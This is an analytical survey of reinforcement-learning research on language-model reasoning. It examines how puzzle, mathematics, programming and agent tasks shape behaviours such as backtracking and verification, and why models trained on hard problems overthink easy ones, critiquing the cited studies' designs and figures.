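Two problems with the same pass rate can require different work, such as searching through many candidates or completing a long calculation without error. If the type of problem matters apart from its difficulty, each type should strengthen different behaviours, as when training on Countdown made backtracking more frequent and subgoal setting less frequent. Researchers have trained models on logic puzzles, mathematics and software tasks, but most of their comparisons change difficulty along with type.

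### A puzzle solved by assuming and going back

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two islanders, Zoey and Oliver. Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight. Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave.

The solver might start by assuming that Zoey is a knight. Her statement is then true, so Oliver is a knave. Oliver's statement is true when its two parts ("Oliver is a knight" and "Zoey is a knave") are both true or both false. Here both are false, so the statement is true, but a knave cannot make a true statement. The solver therefore goes back and assumes that Zoey is a knave. Her statement is then false, so Oliver is a knight. The solver can check this against Oliver's statement, which is now true because both parts are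 true, as a knight's statement must be.

Even this short solution includes backtracking and verification, which are also useful in larger puzzles. With n islanders there are 2ⁿ possible answers, so a first assumption is often wrong. Only one answer fits all the statements, so one careful pass through them will show whether a complete answer is correct. In competition mathematics, by contrast, a wrong result often looks as plausible as the right one.

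But the puzzle can be solved without backtracking. An islander can say "I am a knight if and only if X" only when X is true, whether the speaker is a knight or a knave. A solver who knows this rule can tell from Oliver's statement alone that Zoey is a knave. Training on such puzzles could therefore strengthen either trial and error or the use of rules that make it unnecessary. Xie and colleagues found examples of both in their trained model's answers. One answer applied the formal rule for when an "if P, then Q" statement is false.

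### Training on knights and knaves alone

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a model already tuned to follow instructions, on fewer than 5,000 of these puzzles, each with three to seven islanders. They used REINFORCE++, an algorithm that, like GRPO, does not use a separately learned estimate of reward. An answer earned 1 point for the right format and lost 1 for the wrong one. It earned 2 more points if it identified every islander correctly, lost 1.5 if it got any wrong, and lost 2 if the checker could not read it. The format rules penalised answers that skipped the reasoning, but no rule required reflection.

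The model became much more accurate, even on puzzles with eight islanders, which were not in the training set:

| Islanders | Possible answers | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 40% | 99% |
| 5 | 32 | 11% | 92% |
| 7 | 128 | 2% | 80% |
| 8 | 256 | 1% | 67% |

Over the first 1,000 steps, the average answer grew almost linearly from 500 to 2,000 tokens. The demand view predicts this growth because accuracy, averaged over the five problem sizes in the training set, started at about 17%, close to the range where several retries help most. The cap of 4,096 tokens also left room for about eight answers of the original length.

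Another experiment in the same study suggests that longer answers did not cause the improvement. In one of two further runs, the model became more accurate while its answers got slightly shorter, and in the other its answers kept getting longer without becoming more accurate. The runs differed in settings and puzzle difficulty, so comparing them does not show what made the answers longer. Xie and colleagues conclude that the increase in length is probably a side effect of training.

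They also found that the words "check" and "verify" became slowly more frequent over the first 1,800 steps, with no sudden jump. The model was already reflecting, exploring alternatives and verifying by step 10. They conclude that there was probably no "aha moment" at which complex reasoning appeared.

The starting model could probably already reflect and verify, since these behaviours appeared so early in training. With a batch size of 8, it had trained on no more than about 80 puzzles by step 10, which is very little for learning to reflect from nothing. As *Logic-RL* says, the training puzzles contained no reflection or verification, but they came without worked solutions and could hardly have contained any. Instruction tuning does not seem to have been the source of these behaviours, because Qwen2.5-7B-Base showed nearly the same training curves, and its answers lengthened even faster.

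Answers containing the reflective words "verify" or "re-evaluate" scored significantly higher than answers without them, and answers containing "wait" or "yet" also scored higher. Answers containing "recheck" scored markedly lower. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model writes "recheck" when it is unsure of its answer. Answers with the unhyphenated "reevaluate" also scored lower, although that spelling almost never appeared.

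These are correlations, and the comparison seems to pool puzzles of all sizes. If the model writes "recheck" mostly on seven-person puzzles, the word will be associated with low scores even if rechecking helps. Two spellings of one word also gave opposite results, which is another reason to doubt keyword counts.

### From puzzles to competition mathematics

After training on puzzles alone, the same model also did better in mathematics. Its score rose by 125% on the 2021–2024 AIME problems and by 38% on problems from the AMC, an easier competition. These are relative gains, and models of this size start low on AIME. A model that started at 6%, for example, would reach only 13.5%.

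Memorised puzzle answers could not have helped with mathematics, and Xie and colleagues also tested for memorisation directly. They made small changes to training puzzles, such as replacing one islander's statement, and calculated a memorisation score by multiplying the model's accuracy on the original puzzles by the share of solved puzzles that it failed after the change. A high score means that the model solves many puzzles only in their original form. During reinforcement learning, this score barely rose, and sometimes fell, while accuracy on new puzzles improved. When they instead fine-tuned the model on its own shortest correct answers, the score rose quickly but accuracy improved only slightly.

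A broader set of puzzles gave a similar transfer. In *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) built generators and checkers for 35 kinds of logic task, including Sudoku, ciphers and the game of 24. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on about 16,000 easier puzzles and Qwen2.5-32B-Base on about 33,000 harder ones, with no mathematics in either set. Answers grew longer in both runs, and a growing share contained phrases such as "recheck" or "try again". Part of this rise is probably due to the added length alone, as with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's word counts.

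| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 0.3% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.3% | 76.4% |
| 7B base model trained on puzzles | 10.0% | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Base | 4.5% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 10.0% | 82.2% |
| 32B base model trained on puzzles | 19.6% | 82.0% |

The gains over the base models exaggerate what the models learned from puzzles, because a Qwen base model can improve markedly after training on a single easy problem. The instruction-tuned versions are a fairer comparison. Training on puzzles did no better than ordinary instruction tuning on MATH-500, but it did clearly better on AIME, especially in the larger model. This is reasonable evidence that something learned on puzzles helps with hard mathematics. It could be a habit of checking and searching or just a tendency to write longer answers, and the scores do not show which.

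Liu, Fan and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on a mix of puzzles and mathematics. It did about as well in mathematics as a model trained for the same number of steps on mathematics alone, although it had seen fewer mathematics problems. Puzzles can therefore replace some of the mathematics problems in training.

### Mathematics, programming and checks written as code

Programming problems had a different effect in *SRPO*. The Kwaipilot team trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics alone, programming alone, a mixture of the two, and mathematics followed by a stage that added programming. Training on mathematics steadily lengthened answers and led to careful step-by-step checking. The model trained only on mathematics also began to reason at length before writing code.

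Training on programming alone raised programming scores, but answers stayed short, and the model often wrote code without analysing the problem first. Training on the mixture lengthened answers only a little. Mixed training produced scores of 40.5% on AIME 2024 and 35.1% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, compared with 44.3% and 38.7% for training in stages.

The team concludes that mathematics calls for long reasoning and programming for brevity, so the two conflict when mixed from the start. But the first stage used deliberately challenging mathematics problems, and the team does not report that the programming problems were equally hard for the model. Easier programming problems could also have kept answers short. The base model's existing way of answering may also be a cause. Code itself sets out the steps of a solution, and if the base model usually answers programming prompts with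 code alone, training has little written reasoning to reinforce.

After the staged training, the model sometimes solved a mathematics problem in words and then, without being told to, wrote a program to check the answer. Training on a mixture of task types seems to have led it to apply a programming skill to mathematics. The evidence is one printed example, with no data on how often the model ran such checks or whether they corrected any errors.

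Programming tasks do not seem necessary for a model to check its answers with code. Xu (2026), in *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5 models only on GSM8K and on MATH problems of levels 3 to 5, using an algorithm other than GRPO. In several of the answers printed in the paper, the model checks its result with Python code. Xie and colleagues had considered Qwen2.5-Math-7B as a starting point for their puzzle training, but it kept writing Python code even when they penalised some kinds of formatting. The Qwen models probably learned to combine mathematics with code from their pretraining text, and training on mathematics alone can bring this out.

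A check written as code can also be weaker than it looks. In one of Xu's examples, the model derives a quadratic polynomial P and calculates P(16) = 406. Its program then evaluates the same polynomial at 16, which could catch an arithmetic slip in the last step but not a mistake in deriving the polynomial. Xu does not mention running the programs, so the printed outputs may be the model's predictions of what the code would return.

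### Two sources of tasks for a software agent

Software agents read files, run commands and react to the results over many turns, so they can show persistence or self-correction in their actions as well as in their written reasoning. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained one such agent on eight sources of tasks, keeping the algorithm and settings the same. The agent was an 8-billion-parameter model that had first learned from a stronger model's work on software repairs. The algorithm, RLOO, compares several attempts at the same task, as GRPO does, and the reward depended only on whether an attempt passed the task's tests.

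Average accuracy on three agent benchmarks ranged from 14.1% to 21.7%, depending on the source of training tasks. Near-identical repeats of one run differed by only about 2 points, so the choice of tasks clearly mattered. The best source, pymethods2test, consists of competitive-programming problems rewritten as single Python functions with automatic tests. The model solutions average about 20 lines, and no task involves navigating a large code base.

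Raoof and colleagues compared this source in detail with llm-verifier-freelancer, a set of freelance jobs that a language model had vetted. The agent's behaviour on test tasks changed in opposite directions:

| Measure | Trained on pymethods2test | Trained on llm-verifier-freelancer |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking tokens per run | 30.3 → 65.4 (+116%) | −42% |
| Self-correction phrases per run | 0.63 → 1.14 (+81%) | 19.7 → 8.0 (−59%) |
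| Tool calls per run | 31.3 → 40.9 (+31%) | −8% |
| Turns per run | 40.5 → 53.3 (+32%) | −11% |
| Average reward in training | 0.47 → 0.51, then a collapse to 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.73 |

After training on pymethods2test, the agent solved 18 of 100 real software repairs that it had failed before, and failed only one that it had previously solved. But the percentages overstate how much its reasoning changed, because the agent mostly kept working for longer. Its text grew by 53%, so self-correction phrases per 1,000 tokens rose by only about 18%, and thinking tokens still made up only about 1% of the text.

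Raoof and colleagues attribute the contrast to how easily the agent could improve its reward on each source. On pymethods2test, the average reward stayed near 0.5 and was hard to raise, so the agent gained most by working more thoroughly: thinking longer, making more tool calls and attempting more fixes. On the freelance jobs, the reward climbed steadily as the agent dropped unproductive habits, such as repeating malformed commands. They suggest that the same pressure to explore eventually ruined the pymethods2test run, in which about 80% of attempts came to run out of time. They used a version of the model from before the collapse as the final one.

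Attempts either pass or fail, so the average reward is roughly the average pass rate. The two sources therefore started at similar difficulty, 0.47 and 0.54, so of these comparisons, this one comes closest to testing problem type alone. It is evidence that average difficulty does not determine which behaviours grow. But an average of 0.5 could mean that the agent solves every task half the time, or that it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. The algorithm can learn much only in the first case.

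The way the researchers measured behaviour also makes the two agents hard to compare. Both were trained from the same model, yet before training it produced 0.63 self-correction phrases per run in one set of measurements and 19.7 in the other. This is apparently because the researchers tested one agent on software repairs and the other on financial research tasks. On the financial tasks, the untrained agent often repeated itself without making progress, so almost any successful training might have made it more concise. A fair comparison would test both agents on both sets of tasks.

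The paper's main text calls the best agent's behaviour "compact" and says that a short routine of exploring, patching and submitting replaced loops of thinking and searching. The measurements in its appendix show the opposite on average, although the language model that compared runs before and after training found shorter or less tool-heavy work in 8 of 30 pairs. Room for improvement is a plausible explanation, but it is based on only two runs and uses the reward curves, which are known only after training.

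### Puzzle generators as controlled tests

A puzzle generator can separate type from difficulty better than a collection of existing problems, because researchers can change the difficulty while keeping the type the same. Xie and colleagues could make knights-and-knaves puzzles harder by adding islanders, and Liu, Fan and colleagues could make Sudoku harder by enlarging the grid. For each kind of task, the SynLogic team set the upper limit at the hardest setting where DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's o3-mini solved a puzzle at least once in ten attempts. They set the lower limit at the easiest setting where ordinary chat models succeeded less than half the time.

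These limits kept the puzzles solvable in principle, but they were based on models other than the ones being trained. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Base solved 2.8% of the easier puzzles, and Qwen2.5-32B-Base solved 1.6% of the harder ones. On MATH-500, the same models scored 64.6% and 68.6%. Comparing training on these puzzles with training on ordinary MATH problems would therefore largely mean comparing hard problems with easy ones.

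To separate the effect of problem type from that of difficulty, researchers could measure a model's pass rates on a set of mathematics problems, then adjust the puzzle generator until the puzzles had the same spread of pass rates. They would train one copy of the model on each set, with the same token cap, and count how often each copy checked its work and backtracked on test problems of both kinds. Researchers would have to adjust both sets as the models improved to keep the pass rates equal. None of the studies described here matched puzzles with mathematics this way.

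Even with equal pass rates, the sets would differ in how many correct answers were lucky guesses. A random guess solves a three-person knights-and-knaves puzzle one time in eight. If Xie and colleagues' model guessed at random whenever it could not solve a puzzle by reasoning, its 40% accuracy on these puzzles would mean that it solved only about 31% of them by reasoning. For a mathematics problem with a long numerical answer and the same pass rate, almost none of the correct answers would be lucky guesses.

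Faulty checkers can instead make pass rates too low. Enigmata, another generator-based collection, has 36 families of puzzles in seven categories, and *SAT-RL* (2026) lists 1,901 test puzzles from it, sorted into easy, medium and hard. According to *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), the original checkers for two of the families accepted only one stored solution, even when others were valid. Like a wrong recorded answer in mathematics, such a checker makes a problem look harder than it is and penalises correct solutions.

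The problem types were not matched for difficulty, which weakens the claim in *SRPO* that mathematics brings out reflection and programming does not, because the difference could come from harder mathematics problems. This also weakens the argument in *SynLogic* that puzzles are especially well suited to teaching reflection because solving them often requires trial and backtracking. Mathematics problems with equally low pass rates might have taught as much. The evidence that puzzle training improves mathematics scores does not depend on matched difficulty, because it compares a model's mathematics scores before and after training on puzzles alone.

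## Why models trained on hard problems overthink easy ones

Overthinking is reasoning that continues well past what a problem needs. In a much-cited early account, *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, two of the first models to reason at length. One QwQ answer reproduced in the paper contains 13 solutions to the same question. On mathematics tests, 76 to 80% of QwQ's answers and 59 to 63% of DeepSeek-R1's contained two to four solutions. Both models tended to write more solutions on the easier tests.

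Later models also overthought easy questions. In June 2025, Wan, Xu and colleagues asked two models whether 3.8 or 3.11 is larger (*Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model, used 853 tokens, while GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, used 13. Wan and colleagues suspect that the cause is a reward that credits correctness and ignores length. Such a reward can explain why training doesn't remove unneeded text, but not why models produce it in the first place, since the reward favours neither shorter nor longer correct answers.

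### Wasteful and harmful overthinking

A model that keeps reasoning after it reaches the right answer can either keep that answer or replace it with a wrong one. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) calls the first case verbose overthinking, which only wastes tokens, and the second harmful overthinking.

To tell them apart, they split a model's reasoning into steps at line breaks. Before the first step and after every later one, they inserted a sentence in which the model announces that it has the answer, and let it complete a final answer from there. If this forced answer was right at some point but the model's own final answer was wrong, they counted the case as harmful. They tested two language models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on AIME 2025. All figures are percentages of questions:

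| Model | Test | Correct at the end | Correct at some point | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 55.8 | 77.9 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 33.3 |
| InternS1 | GPQA | 64.4 | 84.7 | 20.3 |
| InternS1 | AIME 2025 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 33.3 |

By this measure, half of Qwen3's wrong answers on GPQA and 80% of those on AIME came after a point where it could have answered correctly.

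These rates are probably too high, because one lucky forced answer is enough to count. Qwen3's reasoning on GPQA averaged about 125 steps, so a model guessing among a few options would have many chances to hit the right one. Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should make harmful overthinking more common on multiple-choice questions, but in their tests of models that handle images and text, the rate was 0.11 on multiple-choice questions and 0.24 on free-form ones. However, the two kinds of question may also differ in difficulty. Luck is a less likely explanation on AIME, where answers are whole numbers up to 999. But Qwen3 answered 25% of the AIME problems correctly before any reasoning, so it may have seen some of them in training.

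Shorter reasoning did not make the answers more stable. When the researchers stopped the image-and-text models once the forced answer had stayed the same for five steps, average reasoning length fell from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but the rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%.

RLVR rewards the two kinds of overthinking differently. Harmful overthinking ends in a wrong answer and receives no reward, so training discourages it whenever other attempts at the problem succeed. Wasteful overthinking receives the full reward because the answer is still correct. Most overthinking on easy problems must be wasteful, since nearly every attempt at them ends correctly.

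### Longer answers to problems already solved

Tang and colleagues had noticed that answers to simple questions kept getting longer during training. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this growth more systematically in *Anti-Length Shift* and called it length shift. They first collected problems that the model already solved on every attempt at the start of training. A group in which every attempt succeeds gives GRPO no training signal, and the team used no KL penalty, so these problems could not directly make answers longer or shorter.

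Answers to easy problems grew longer in both the training and test sets. The growth on test problems is stronger evidence that the effect came from training on other problems, because test problems never contribute to an update. A training problem that the model always solves contributes nothing at first, but the model may later fail it, and its group of answers then affects the update.

The researchers also fine-tuned the same starting model on example solutions, without reinforcement learning, and its answers to the always-solved problems became longer too. Answers can therefore lengthen without a reward. However, if the example solutions were long, imitating them would be enough to produce this result.

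Next, they counted words associated with reasoning, such as "wait", "however" and "verify", in answers to easy test problems (pass rate of 1) and hard ones (pass rate below 0.6). During reinforcement learning, the counts and answer length rose on both groups, and the counts rose more on the hard problems.

Wu and colleagues attribute the overthinking to the model's use of one set of weights for all problems. If attempts at hard problems succeed more often when the model writes "wait" after a result and recalculates, training makes "wait" more probable after a result. The same change in the weights makes the model more likely to reconsider its results on easy problems. Each "wait" tends to start another stretch of reasoning, so a small rise in the frequency of such words can add a lot of text. Because the model still solves the easy problems every time, its attempts at them produce no update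 that would reverse the change.

*POPE* (2026) provides separate evidence that training on one problem affects another. It added a single easy problem to training on a single hard one. Compared with training on the hard problem alone, the model learned it slightly faster when the text of the two problems was closely related, but much more slowly when the text was unrelated. This suggests that the spread of a habit could depend on how similar the problems are, although the experiment measured success rather than response length, and tested how an easy problem affects a hard one rather than the reverse.

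The word counts add less to the argument than they seem to. The list of about 50 words includes "then", "next", "therefore" and "thus", which occur in almost any mathematical text, so longer text alone would raise the counts.

Length shift also does not appear in every model. DeepScaleR-Preview is a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B that another team trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, raising the token cap in stages. In Wu and colleagues' tests, its answers on MATH-500 averaged 3,102 tokens, down from 5,483 before that training. The original model already solved 84% of these problems, so most of them were easy for it. Its answers may have become shorter because they were very long to begin with, as may also have happened in the experiments that varied difficulty.

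### Cutting off the longest answers

The team's remedy, dynamic outlier truncation, acts only on groups in which every attempt is correct. For each such group, it computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the answer lengths and sets a limit of

$$T = \mu + 3\sigma$$

If a response exceeds the limit by at least 32 tokens, the algorithm cuts it to the limit and rescores it. With a mean of 1,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 200, for example, it would cut a response of 1,800 tokens to 1,600. The cut usually removes the final answer, so the response now counts as a failure. In the team's groups of 32, a single failure has an advantage of −5.57 and each of the 31 successes has +0.18. The group now produces an update that discourages the unusually long response.

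The rule needs large groups. In a group of eight, no answer can lie more than 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, so the rule would never cut anything.

Truncation affected fewer than 0.5% of the answers sampled in training. The published results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B look dramatic, but the token cap changed as well:

| Version of the model | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | AMC accuracy | AMC tokens |
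|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 15,498 | 64.1% | 10,316 |
| 8,000-token cap, no truncation | 51.5% | 6,879 | 81.3% | 4,851 |
| 8,000-token cap, truncation | 52.2% | 5,151 | 80.6% | 3,140 |
| 4,000-token cap, truncation | 43.1% | 3,342 | 77.5% | 2,281 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise the last row, in which the model uses 78% fewer tokens on AIME than before training and is more accurate. But the second row shows that most of the saving does not depend on truncation. With the 8,000-token cap, training without truncation accounts for about five-sixths of the tokens saved on AIME. The stricter cap then shortened answers further and reduced accuracy by 9 points. All versions could write up to 32,768 tokens in testing, so the models had learned to write shorter answers.

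Comparing the second and third rows better isolates the effect of truncation, which shortened answers by a quarter on AIME and by about a third on AMC, with little change in accuracy. Since truncation acted only on problems that the model always solved, the shorter AIME answers suggest that habits also spread from easy problems to hard ones. The evidence would be stronger with separate figures for each AIME problem, because the reduction could have come from problems the model had learned to solve every time.

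Cutting outliers only in all-correct groups seems to matter. When the team also cut them in other groups, AIME accuracy was 47.8% instead of 52.2%, which fits the idea that some very long attempts at hard problems contain useful work.

A test on Qwen3-4B used a cap of 32,000 tokens, which should have had much less effect. Answers became 58% shorter on MATH-500 and 20% shorter on the harder AIME 2024, with no loss of accuracy. But the test had no comparison run without truncation, and Wang and colleagues found that the related Qwen3-8B also shortened its answers substantially under plain GRPO.

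### Credit for text after the answer

Overthinking may instead result from GRPO reinforcing every part of a correct attempt equally, including any checks after the answer. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, propose that this creates a feedback loop. If successful attempts contain slightly more text after the answer than failed ones, training makes such text more common.

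Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, rewarding only correctness and format. A program went through each attempt sentence by sentence and marked the first point where it could extract the correct answer. During training, words related to checking became more frequent both before and after that point. The researchers regard the increase before it as consistent with useful checking and the increase after it as a sign of overthinking.

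In one example, a walk takes 3 hours and 24 minutes, and the problem asks for the time in minutes. Early in training, the model fails to convert the time correctly. Later, it correctly answers 204. Later still, it answers 204, adds a section verifying the result, and then repeats the answer.

A failed attempt may never reach the right answer, so the researchers needed another measure to compare failed and successful attempts. They counted how often each attempt repeated its final answer after first stating it. Successful attempts did so more often than failed attempts at the same problem, which is the imbalance the feedback loop requires. Some of these repetitions may have been useful, though. The model has no access to the program that detects the correct answer, so a habit of checking every result will catch some mistakes but also produce redundant checks when the result is right.

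A short calculation shows where the loop can operate. Suppose that a share s of the successful attempts and a share f of the failed ones contain extra text after their answer. In a group of G attempts at a problem with pass rate p, the advantages of all the attempts with such text add up to

$$G\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(s-f)$$

With eight attempts, s = 0.6 and f = 0.5, the total is 0.40 at a pass rate of 0.5, 0.24 at 0.9 and zero at 1. Credit for text after the answer therefore cannot directly lengthen answers to problems the model always solves. The habit has to form on problems it sometimes fails and then spread through the shared weights, as Wu and colleagues propose.

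The two explanations are thus partly complementary, but they differ on why the habit grows. Wu and colleagues assume that it helps on hard problems, whereas in Wei and colleagues' account it only has to occur alongside success. The loop Wei and colleagues describe could also run on fairly easy problems, such as those with a pass rate of 0.9, without any hard ones in the training set.

Wei and colleagues' remedy, dynamic rollout editing, looks for a safe stopping point after the correct answer appears. It removes the later reasoning, lets the model write its final response again and adds this edited attempt to the group. An edited attempt that is still correct scores 1, an unedited correct one 0 and a wrong one −1. The part of the reasoning that the two versions share is left out of the loss for the original, so that training does not penalise the steps that led to the answer. The researchers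 applied the method to three Qwen3 models, using the 17,000 mathematics problems from the DAPO project. The table shows averages over five tests in mathematics, science and programming:

| Model | Thinking tokens: before → GRPO → editing | Accuracy: before → GRPO → editing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 17,407 → 16,739 → 12,545 | 71.82% → 71.51% → 72.25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13,609 → 13,365 → 10,572 | 63.62% → 63.15% → 63.86% |
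| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 14,572 → 13,238 → 10,979 | 80.76% → 78.66% → 79.78% |

On a selection of AIME 2024 problems, most of the reduction was in text that followed the first appearance of the correct answer. The models can evidently do without much of this text. But editing also rewards shorter attempts directly, so its success does not show that GRPO's way of assigning credit created the text. Plain GRPO made answers slightly shorter in all three models, so the proposed loop produced no net growth there. The comparison also favours editing, because the researchers chose its saved version by a length target but generally used the versions saved after 100 steps for the other methods.

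### An experiment to separate the two causes

An experiment could vary the difficulty of the training problems and the credit for later text independently. One training set would contain problems with a pass rate near 0.2, and the other would contain problems with a pass rate near 0.8. GRPO's updates have the same overall strength for both sets, because √(p(1−p)), where p is the pass rate, is 0.4 at both rates. As the model improved, the researchers would have to replace problems to keep the two pass rates apart.

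For each set, one run would use ordinary GRPO and another would exclude all text after the first stated answer from the loss. The exclusion would have to cover both correct and wrong attempts, because excluding later text only from correct ones would penalise it on balance. All four runs would otherwise use the same starting model, token cap and loss. The outcome measured would be the length of answers to new problems that the starting model always solves.

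If models carry over useful habits from hard problems, these answers should lengthen more after training at a pass rate of 0.2 than at the other pass rate, even when later text earns no credit. If credit for later text causes the growth, withholding that credit should stop it at both pass rates. The position of the extra text would be weaker evidence, because a model that learns to recheck intermediate results may also recheck its final answer.

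None of the studies described here changed only the share of hard problems in training and measured the length of answers to easy ones. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that prolonged training on hard problems lowered average accuracy on MATH-500, apparently because the model forgot how to solve easy problems, but it does not report the length of these answers. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) compares training on easy, medium and hard problems for 400 steps each, but it measures how much the written reasoning reveals about the model's answer.

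The single-problem runs in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* come closest to testing how difficulty affects response length. The paper reports that training on hard problems lengthened responses, and attributes this to internal features for connecting words and filler, which weakened under training on easy or medium problems. If that is right, the habit that carries over to easy problems may not be useful even on hard ones. But training on one hard problem, the geometry question with the lucky guesses, made answers to other problems much shorter, so whether responses grow or shrink depends on which attempts earn the reward. Bounhar and colleagues instead kept more easy problems in the training set to hold length down.

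## Whether keeping easy problems in training shortens answers

In *Shorter but not Worse*, Bounhar and colleagues argue that the common practice of removing easy problems from training makes models long-winded. The remaining harder problems need long solutions, so most of the answers rewarded in training are long, and the model learns to write at length on all problems. Keeping easier problems would counteract this because short, correct solutions would also earn reward. If the argument holds, keeping them should shorten answers even when the reward doesn't depend on length.

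### Two stages of training without a length penalty

The team trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at great length. They used GRPO with groups of 16 attempts, a cap of 16,384 tokens, and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. For the first stage, which used about 14,200 mathematics problems, they removed problems that the model always solved and gave moderately easy ones extra weight. They report keeping problems that the model never solved, but according to the project's code repository, MBZUAI's *Frugal-Thinking*, those were removed too. The discrepancy matters little because under GRPO the model learns nothing from a problem until at least one attempt succeeds.

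The second stage used about 14,500 harder problems of gradually rising difficulty. The researchers tested each version of the model with a cap of 42,000 tokens:

| Test | Mean tokens: before → stage 1 → stage 2 | Accuracy (%): before → stage 1 → stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-Plus (grade-school word problems) | 1,792 → 2,124 → 1,893 | 89.1 → 89.2 → 89.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 2,074 → 2,013 → 1,950 | 38.6 → 39.9 → 39.5 |
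| MATH-500 | 5,466 → 3,575 → 3,162 | 97.6 → 95.0 → 95.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 8,882 → 6,926 → 6,290 | 67.2 → 63.6 → 70.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 21,090 → 10,604 → 9,368 | 73.3 → 60.0 → 70.0 |
| Omni-MATH-Hard (olympiad-level mathematics) | 29,642 → 12,380 → 11,612 | 4.6 → 35.8 → 47.4 |
| Average | 11,491 → 6,270 → 5,712 | 61.7 → 63.9 → 68.5 |

Answers ended up half as long on average, and about 90% of the reduction came in the first stage. The AIME scores correspond to first 22, then 18 and finally 21 of the 30 problems solved. The final difference of one problem is too small to show whether accuracy fell, and the temporary drop of four may be partly due to chance.

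The rise in average accuracy comes entirely from Omni-MATH-Hard. The average over the other five tests falls from 73.1% to 72.8%. The starting model's 4.6% on Omni-MATH-Hard is hard to believe, because SmolLM3-3B, a smaller model that scored only 30% on AIME 2025, reached 35.3% on the same test.

Answers that reached the test's 42,000-token cap probably explain part of the low score, but not all of it. The mean length was 29,642 tokens, so at most 71% of answers can have reached the cap. At least 29% ended earlier, yet fewer than 5% were marked correct. Another language model graded this test, and some of the gain may come from answers that it could interpret only after training changed their form.

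### How much the token cap could explain

Bounhar and colleagues report no run without the easy problems, so their results do not show how long answers would have been after training on a harder set. Problems in the second stage were harder, yet answers still became slightly shorter. The researchers interpret this as brevity carried over from the first stage, but another cause present in both stages could also explain it.

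The most obvious possible explanation for the shorter answers is the cap on answer length during training. Before training, the model averaged 21,090 tokens on AIME 2025, well above the cap of 16,384. The reward included no length penalty, but an attempt that reached the cap received no reward, however sound its reasoning, so training discouraged it whenever another attempt at the same problem finished and succeeded. The researchers report that answers that hit the cap dominated early training, and that both their share and the mean answer length then dropped sharply.

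Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, trained the same Qwen3 model with a cap of 16,000 tokens to shorten its answers. On AIME 2025, mean length fell from 20,900 to 16,000 tokens after 200 steps, while accuracy, averaged over eight attempts per problem, went from 75.8% to 76.3%. They trained only on easy problems, so their run also can't show whether the cap or the easy problems shortened the answers. But in Wang and colleagues' experiment, plain GRPO shortened Qwen3-8B's answers by about a third without putting extra weight on easy problems.

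The cap may also discourage long answers more effectively when training includes easy problems. On an easy problem, an attempt that reaches the cap is usually a rare failure, so GRPO discourages it strongly. On a very hard problem, all 16 attempts may reach the cap, in which case none of them affects the model.

Training four copies of the model could test whether easy problems shorten answers by themselves. Two copies would train with easy problems and two without, and in each pair one copy would be capped at 16,000 tokens and the other at 42,000. If easy problems do have this effect by themselves, they should also shorten answers under the higher cap.

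### Which answers became shorter

On GSM-Plus, the easiest mathematics test, answers grew by 19% during the stage that emphasised easy problems and ended 6% longer than before training. AIME 2025 and Omni-MATH-Hard, where answers had been longest, accounted for 86% of the total reduction. The training therefore shortened answers to hard problems without reducing overthinking on easy ones.

Bounhar and colleagues suggest that the model adapts its effort and that answers to simple problems can't be shortened much. But Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, a larger model in the same comparison, scored 90.3% on GSM-Plus with 1,373 tokens per answer, so some shortening was possible. The cap explains the pattern more easily, because it puts little direct pressure on answers of around 2,000 tokens and a great deal on answers of 20,000. If the model had learned to prefer brevity from easy problems, its answers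 should have become shorter on GSM-Plus first.

In the repository's second run, which used that larger model, mean answer length fell only from 9,946 to 9,537 tokens in the first stage, then to 7,326 in the second. Most of the shortening came while the model trained on harder problems, the reverse of what happened with the smaller model. The cap does not explain this timing either, because the larger model also averaged more than 16,384 tokens on AIME 2025 before training.

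MBZUAI does not list the larger model's answer length on each test after training, but one can calculate it from the published efficiency scores. With accuracy a and mean length L, the score is

$$a\,\exp\left(-3\,\frac{L-L_{\min}}{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}\right)$$

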